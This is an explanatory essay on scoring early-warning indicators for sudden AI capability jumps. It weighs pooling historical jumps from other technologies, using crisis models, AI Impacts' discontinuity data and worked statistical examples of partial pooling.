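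### What separated the systems that held up

Fixing a model before the events made its test fair but did not guarantee that it would predict well. Bussière and Mulder's equation was nine years old when it passed its test in 2008. The signals model was fixed before the Asian crises but lost more than half its skill when tested on them.

Simple models generally held up better on new data. The seven-coefficient equation failed on slightly different data, while the signals model, tuned on about 70 crises, kept some predictive power. However, Frankel and Rose's model failed to predict the 1997 crises, even though its results had changed little when Berg and Pattillo updated them to 1996.

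The models were also better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis would come. Borensztein expected this, because a sudden loss of confidence can push a weak economy into crisis at almost any time. The two private models that tried to predict the next few months were among the worst that IMF staff tracked. An AI indicator may likewise show that conditions favor a jump without giving a useful date, and scoring it over a twelve-month window would count many such warnings as false alarms.

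Forbes's complaint about outdated targets could apply to AI sooner than it did to currencies. An indicator tuned to predict jumps on coding benchmarks might keep its hit rate even after those benchmarks no longer measure what policymakers worry about.

These examples don't show how much an analyst should discount an AI indicator's score on past data. The signals model is only one model, and its decline was measured over a single 20-month period dominated by crises in one region. The examples are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to re-examine famous systems, which became famous by doing well on past data. Their scores therefore had more room to fall than a typical indicator's.

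Currency crises occur in many countries with similar institutions, and great earthquakes come from faults that change very little in a century. But AI companies change their methods every few years, and an indicator that worked for one method may not predict jumps produced by the next. Financial and seismic records can't be used to estimate how often indicators will fail for this reason.

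## Whether adding jumps from other technologies helps

Unlike currency and earthquake records, the history of technology includes changes of method, such as aircraft replacing ships on fast Atlantic crossings and nuclear weapons replacing chemical explosives. It also includes far more jumps than AI does, so an analyst could score an indicator on past technologies and add those cases to the few from AI.

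Adding jumps from other technologies would narrow the interval on the hit rate. If an analyst sets the threshold using only those other jumps, it can't be tuned to the AI jumps, which can then provide a fair test. Even without an indicator, past technologies provide a base rate, the frequency of jumps in general, which largely determines how many alarms will be false.

On the other hand, jumps in other technologies had different causes. For example, an indicator based on how much AI contributes to AI research has no counterpart in the history of bridges. Engineers measured progress in metres or knots, and some records stood for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months.

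Pooling can also hide an indicator's failure on AI. Suppose an indicator catches 60% of 30 jumps in other technologies but only 30% of five AI jumps. If its alarms cover 30% of the record, it does no better than chance on AI. With all 35 jumps pooled, chance alone would produce 16 or more hits less than 5% of the time, so 16 hits would pass a test at the 5% level. The indicator would reach 16 about nine times in ten. The test would correctly show that the indicator works for technologies on average, but a reader interested in AI would wrongly conclude that it works for AI.

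### When full pooling reduces the error

Suppose instead that the indicator's true hit rate on AI jumps is 80%, and the analyst has five AI jumps and 30 from elsewhere, all independent. The estimate from the AI jumps alone is right on average but varies by chance. Its expected squared error is

0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032

The square root, 17.9 percentage points, is the typical size of the error.

Full pooling divides all the hits by all 35 jumps. If the true rate elsewhere is lower by d, the pooled estimate will be too low by 30d/35 on average. It also varies by chance, though less than before. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

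(30d/35)² + [5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 30 × (0.8 − d)(0.2 + d)]/35²

This expands to 0.710d² + 0.0147d + 0.0046. It equals 0.032 when d is 0.186, so full pooling reduces the expected squared error only if the true rate elsewhere is less than about 19 percentage points below AI's. If the rate elsewhere is higher than AI's, pooling always helps in this example, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

Giving the other technologies less weight than their number implies can do better than either extreme. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, with the last two columns using the weight that makes it smallest:

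| True rate elsewhere | AI jumps only | Full pooling | Best weighting | Weight on other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 71% |
| 80% | 17.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 70% | 17.9 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 65% |
| 60% | 17.9 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 40% |
| 50% | 17.9 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 25% |

Collecting more jumps from other technologies does not reduce the harm from a large gap between their rate and AI's. With only five outside jumps, full pooling helps if the gap is below 22 percentage points. With an unlimited number, the limit is 18 points, because the outside jumps then determine the whole estimate. Pooling is also less useful when there are more AI jumps, and with 20 AI jumps and 30 outside jumps, the limit falls to 11 points.

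Five AI jumps are too few to show whether the gap is below 19 points. If the true rates are 80% and 60%, the estimated gap has a standard error of 20 points, so a rough 95% interval would extend 39 points either way.

Full pooling would also hide the problem by producing a narrow interval. Four hits out of five in AI and 18 out of 30 elsewhere give a pooled rate of 63%, with an exact interval of 45% to 79%. That interval is much narrower than the 28% to 99.5% from the AI jumps alone, but it excludes the true AI rate of 80%.

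### Partial pooling

Partial pooling chooses the weights from the data. It assumes that each technology has its own true hit rate, and that these rates vary around a common average μ (mu) with a standard deviation τ (tau). Each technology's hits then vary by chance around its own rate. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, the estimate for a technology with n jumps is

(hits + κμ)/(n + κ), where κ = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

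κ (kappa) is like the number of imaginary jumps in a Bayesian prior, except that the other technologies determine that number and how many of the jumps are hits. If technologies differ little, τ is small and κ is large, so each technology's estimate moves close to the average. If they differ a lot, each estimate stays close to that technology's own record.

Suppose the average hit rate is 60%. The table compares AI, which has four hits in five jumps, with another technology, which has 24 hits in 30. Both have an observed hit rate of 80%.

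| Spread of true rates (τ) | Imaginary jumps added (κ) | Estimate for AI | Estimate for the other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 23 | 64% | 71% |
| 20 points | 5 | 70% | 77% |
| 30 points | 1.7 | 75% | 79% |

AI's estimate moves further toward the average in every row because AI has a shorter record. But that estimate ranges from 64% to 75% depending on τ, and a few technologies provide very little information about τ.

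Three technologies are too few to estimate τ, the standard deviation of hit rates across technologies, even if we knew their true hit rates exactly. If those three rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from 5 points to more than 50, the largest value possible, assuming hit rates follow a bell curve. With the same standard deviation, ten technologies would narrow the interval to between 7 and 18 points, and 30 would narrow it to between 8 and 13. Thirty jumps from three technologies are therefore much less useful for estimating τ than 30 jumps from 30 technologies.

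Observed hit rates are also noisy. If three technologies have five jumps each and all share a true rate of 80%, the best and worst observed rates will differ by at least 40 points 43% of the time, which an analyst could easily mistake for a real difference. Real differences can also be missed. If the true rates are 90%, 70% and 50%, the three records will be within one hit of each other about one time in five. The best-fitting value of τ may then be zero, which turns partial pooling back into full pooling.

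With so few groups, the analyst has to assume a plausible range for τ and should publish the estimate for several values in it. The model also treats AI as another technology from the same population. If the analyst has a specific reason to expect the indicator to work differently for AI, such as the use of AI to develop AI, pulling the AI estimate toward the average will make it worse.

### Collections of past jumps

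The best-known collection of jumps in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years' worth of progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

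AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only 63 separate events caused them. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set a record both for passengers and for military payloads. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. Just ten events produced discontinuities that were both. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes what may have been behind them:

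| Event | Measure | Size in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
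| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A weapon meant to damage morale |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and very high spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads | About 500 | Missiles must fly very fast to go that far |
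| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new family of materials |

It is hard to think of one indicator that would have risen before all ten. Research spending might have risen before nuclear weapons, but probably not before the Paris Gun, since the Germans may have been able to build one for some time without seeing much point in it.

These jumps are also far larger than any recent jump in AI. The first reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview each put progress less than a year ahead of its earlier trend, so an analyst who applied AI Impacts' ten-year minimum to AI would have no recent jumps to pool.

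Changes in the rate of growth are a closer match. Grace counts 15 trends with at least one fairly sharp change of pace. AI Impacts reports these examples:

| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest temperature of superconduction | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
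| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

The change in book production after the invention of printing is closest in size to the AI speed-up of 2024, but its data points are 50 or 100 years apart, which is many times the length of the AI record.

### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. Averaged across trends, the rate of such jumps was about 0.1% a year. That figure depends on the method of averaging, because some trends go back thousands of years with poor data. When AI Impacts counted every year of every trend equally, the rate was around 0.02% a year.

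Both figures probably overstate how common jumps are in technology as a whole. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them and expected the result to be heavily skewed toward large jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in errors, which was based on just two years of results. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable departure was in 2008, when they were four years ahead of trend. Even if these were a random sample of AI trends, finding no such jumps in two trends would be compatible with as many as 84% of AI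 trends having one.

The frequency of jumps varied widely with the kind of measure. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends that roughly measured how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3. Many AI benchmarks are probably closer to measures of performance, so the overall average of 2.3 may be much too high for them. However, the 0.3 figure comes from only six trends, with two discontinuities between them.

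The number of discontinuities also depends on the shape of the expected trend. Two measures of British warship size had eleven and six discontinuities when the expected trend was linear or exponential, but none when it was hyperbolic, meaning that it rises toward infinity as it approaches a fixed date.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and reading about each one. Sempere judged that 19 had progressed abruptly at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Sempere considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the technologies (exact 95% interval 13% to 38%). Sempere guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which puts the share of technologies with a large, robust jump at about 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

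That comparison suggests selection inflated AI Impacts' frequencies, but the two surveys also judged jumps differently. Of the eight technologies that appeared in both, Sempere thought seven had plausibly had a big jump, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

Sempere's yearly rate is even less certain than the share. The average time from a technology's first mention to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750 cut the average to 88 years, or about 1% a year. Because choices like these can change the base rate tenfold, it is useful only as a rough guide.

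Even a rough guide can be informative. Suppose an indicator detects 80% of large jumps and gives an alarm in 10% of quiet years. If large jumps occur in 0.1% of years, fewer than one in a hundred years with an alarm will contain one. Smaller jumps like the one in 2024 may be far more common, but their rate has to come from data that define a jump the same way.

### Whether there are any readings to score

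AI Impacts recorded the value and date of each advance and the trend before it, and Sempere recorded whether and when a jump occurred. Neither collection contains readings of a separate indicator before each jump, sets a threshold for one, or notes when it was crossed, so nobody can count hits, false alarms or lead times from these data. The 63 events are evidence of how often jumps happen, but they add no cases to the test of an AI indicator.

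Grace does mention one quantity, speed, that might have given a warning. In the 1950s, rocket speeds were rising more quickly than aircraft speeds. A missile needs a very high speed to cross an ocean unpowered for most of its flight. Someone following both trends could have predicted that the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump once rockets reached that speed.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 had a similar history. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft could not compete for the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships.

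These two cases suggest that how close a fast-improving newcomer is to a threshold that has kept it out of the competition could be an indicator for several technologies. An AI analyst might look for a method that is improving quickly but is still too unreliable to use. To test this indicator, someone would have to reconstruct the newcomers' progress year by year and set the alarm rule without looking at the jumps. They would also have to include newcomers that approached a threshold but never crossed it, because a sample of known jumps contains no false alarms.

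The collection allows a crude test of whether a jump is followed by faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. That is a hit rate of 93%, with an exact interval of 68% to 99.8%. But 20 trends had at least one discontinuity, so in at least six of them no discontinuity coincided with a sharp change of pace. Where the two did coincide, the discontinuity gave no advance warning. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

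### Pooling forecast errors

The strongest case for pooling comes from research on ordinary progress. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examined how far to trust forecasts of a technology's cost. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test a forecasting method on any one technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and milk production, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly.

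In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently raises the expected path of costs. To forecast, they averaged the last m yearly changes and assumed that costs would keep changing at that rate. The error at a horizon of h years has two sources, the shocks still to come and the error in the estimated average. Its standard deviation is

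K × √(h + h²/m)

where K is the technology's yearly volatility. Dividing each error by this quantity, with K estimated from the same m changes, puts all technologies and horizons on one scale.

For example, when m and h are both five, the square root is 3.2. The estimated volatility is 0.24 for transistors and 0.02 for milk, so a typical error after five years would be a factor of about 2.1 in the cost of transistors but only about 7% in the cost of milk. Pooling the raw errors would have mixed two very different technologies. Under the model, both sets of errors should follow the same distribution after rescaling.

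Farmer and Lafond tested this by treating each past date as the present and forecasting the years that followed. With m set to five, this gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. The basic model underestimated the expected squared errors by about a factor of two. Adding a correlation between one year's shock and the next fixed this, and the pooled errors then matched the predicted distribution.

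They had to use the same correlation for all the technologies because the individual records were too short to estimate it separately, but they let each technology keep its own rate of improvement and volatility. They expected the true correlation to vary, but a shared value that was somewhat wrong gave better forecasts than separate values that were mostly noise. This is the same trade-off as in the example of five AI jumps.

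The 8,212 forecasts overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones. By the paper's formula, the 79-year record for milk contributes 2,701 forecasts, a third of the total, while a 13-year record contributes 28. Farmer and Lafond used simulations to account for the overlap, and found that weighting every technology equally did not materially change the results. The pattern of errors also kept its shape when they repeatedly dropped half the technologies at random.

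A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared these forecasts with ones based on cumulative production, an approach known as Wright's law. It found that Wright's law did only slightly better and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Running a second method on the same technologies therefore adds little independent evidence.

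This research supports pooling data from other technologies for a limited purpose. The central forecast for solar panels came from solar data alone, and the other technologies were used to estimate how much confidence to place in it. An AI analyst could similarly use other technologies to help judge how often steady progress will look like a jump.

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.10 a year on average, with a volatility of 0.10, which is close to the typical relation in the data. An analyst compares the average pace over five years with the average over the next five. Even though the underlying rate has not changed, the later pace will be at least double the earlier one about 15% of the time in the basic model, and about 17% of the time with the correlation that Farmer and Lafond estimated. An analyst who counted every such doubling as a jump would therefore report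 many jumps that are only noise.

It is uncertain whether this applies directly to AI, because the 53 technologies were all improving and the data measure costs rather than benchmark scores. The model also has no separate term for sudden changes of trend. Such changes occurred in the data and affected the errors, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. The pooled errors may therefore help someone forecast the cost of solar panels, but they contain no indicator that would predict the rare breaks that interest an analyst of AI jumps.

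### An indicator for important research

James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an indicator and scored it. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* describes their system, DELPHI, which searches the growing network of connections between papers, authors and institutions for early signs that a scientific paper will become important. A paper counts as important if it ranks in the top 5% five years after publication, according to a measure of how central it is in the network.

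Reports of DELPHI's success differ. According to MIT News, it found all the pioneering papers on experts' list of key biotechnologies, sometimes within a year of publication. Horizons' *Scientific quality* reports that it correctly predicted in 19 out of 20 cases whether a paper would reach the top 5%, using 29 indicators and biotechnology journals from 1980 to 2019.

If DELPHI flagged 19 out of 20 important biotechnologies, its hit rate has an exact interval of 75% to 99.9%. But if it classified 19 out of 20 of all papers correctly, as Horizons words it, the result may show no skill. By definition, 95% of papers are outside the top 5%, so someone who never flagged a paper would also be right 19 times out of 20. Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem.

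MIT News does not give the number of false alarms, which would settle the question. Suppose DELPHI correctly classified 95% of important papers and 95% of the others. Among 10,000 papers, 500 of them important, it would flag 475 important papers and 475 of the other 9,500. Half its alarms would be false, even with a hit rate of 95%. A list of known successes can't be used to count false alarms, because every paper on it is important.

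MIT News reports that DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as simple citation counts did. That suggests real skill, provided both methods flagged about the same number of papers. Weis and Jacobson also named 50 recent papers they expected to have a high impact by 2023. This is a better test than the experts' list, since any of the 50 that fell short counts as a false alarm.

Even a good result would be hard to add to the AI record, because DELPHI predicts which papers other researchers will build on, while an AI indicator has to predict when capabilities will rise sharply. A paper can become central to its field without a sudden rise in the technology's capabilities.

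### Lessons from pooling countries

Economists have debated pooling data across countries for longer, because a single country rarely has enough financial crises to fit a model. Financial crises are also much more alike than jumps in technologies as different as pyramids and superconductors. Even so, van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008), in *A cautious note on the use of panel models*, question the assumption that the same factors cause crises everywhere. They propose grouping similar countries first and pooling data only within each group.

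Davis, Karim and Liadze found evidence for that concern in banking crises. They fitted three types of model separately to Asia and Latin America, and then to both together. The factors associated with crises differed markedly between the regions, so they concluded that global samples are inappropriate.

A model that describes past differences better can still predict worse. *Early warning systems for sovereign debt crises* (2006) compares models of government default in 96 developing economies from 1983 to 2002. Measures of fit strongly favoured complex models that let the effect of each economic factor vary across countries and over time, but simpler models were better at forecasting data they had not seen. The differences between countries may have been real, but the data were too limited to estimate them accurately enough to improve the forecasts.

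Both results are consistent with the trade-off in the table. Pooling biases the estimates when groups differ, but estimating each group separately is noisy when groups are small. With five AI jumps, a separate estimate is very noisy, so some pooling could help even if AI is somewhat different from other technologies. Clustering is a reasonable way to limit the bias, but it needs enough cases to identify the clusters. With one confirmed recent AI jump, an analyst would have to choose similar technologies by judgment, and should do so before seeing how the indicator performed on them.

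Rare events cause a further problem when each group gets its own baseline rate. If a country has had no crises, an ordinary model estimates its baseline probability as zero, which is hardly believable. *Penalized maximum likelihood estimation of logit-based early warning systems* (Pigini) addresses rare crises with a method that penalises extreme estimates. Partial pooling has a similar effect because it moves each technology's estimate toward the average, so a technology with two hits in two jumps would have an estimated hit rate below 100%.

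### What to check before pooling

The indicator has to mean the same thing in each technology. An analyst could track research spending and the number of researchers in many technologies, including semiconductors and AI. The share of code that AI writes has no obvious equivalent before computers. Replacing it with the share of factory work done by machines might add cases, but it would test a different indicator.

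Jumps in other technologies must also be defined the same way as jumps in AI. If AI jumps are doublings of pace, the analyst should look for doublings in the original data on superconductors or aircraft. The new list could differ greatly from AI Impacts' list. It could include modest accelerations that AI Impacts ignored and exclude isolated leaps such as the *Great Eastern*, because nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

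A twelve-month warning window doesn't suit every technology, because some develop much more slowly than others. One option is to measure the window in doublings. With METR's four-month doubling time for task length, twelve months is three doublings. For books after the invention of printing, three doublings took 129 years. So much else can change in 129 years that a hit within that window would mean little, even though the rescaling might be fair in principle. Pooling technologies whose pace is within a few times that of AI, such as computer hardware, is safer than relying on rescaling alone.

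As a final check on whether the outside cases improve predictions, the analyst removes one AI jump, estimates its chance of being a hit with and without the other technologies, and repeats this for each AI jump. Suppose the AI record is four hits out of five, and the outside record is 18 out of 30. Predictions based only on the other four AI jumps have an average squared error of 0.25. Adding the outside cases lowers it to 0.20, which favours pooling.

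If the indicator had also caught the fifth AI jump, predicting each AI jump from the other AI jumps alone would give an error of zero, while pooling would give an error of 0.12. This would reverse the result, so a single jump can determine whether pooling appears to help. The fairest version of this test would use AI jumps that have not happened yet, with the pooled estimate published beforehand.
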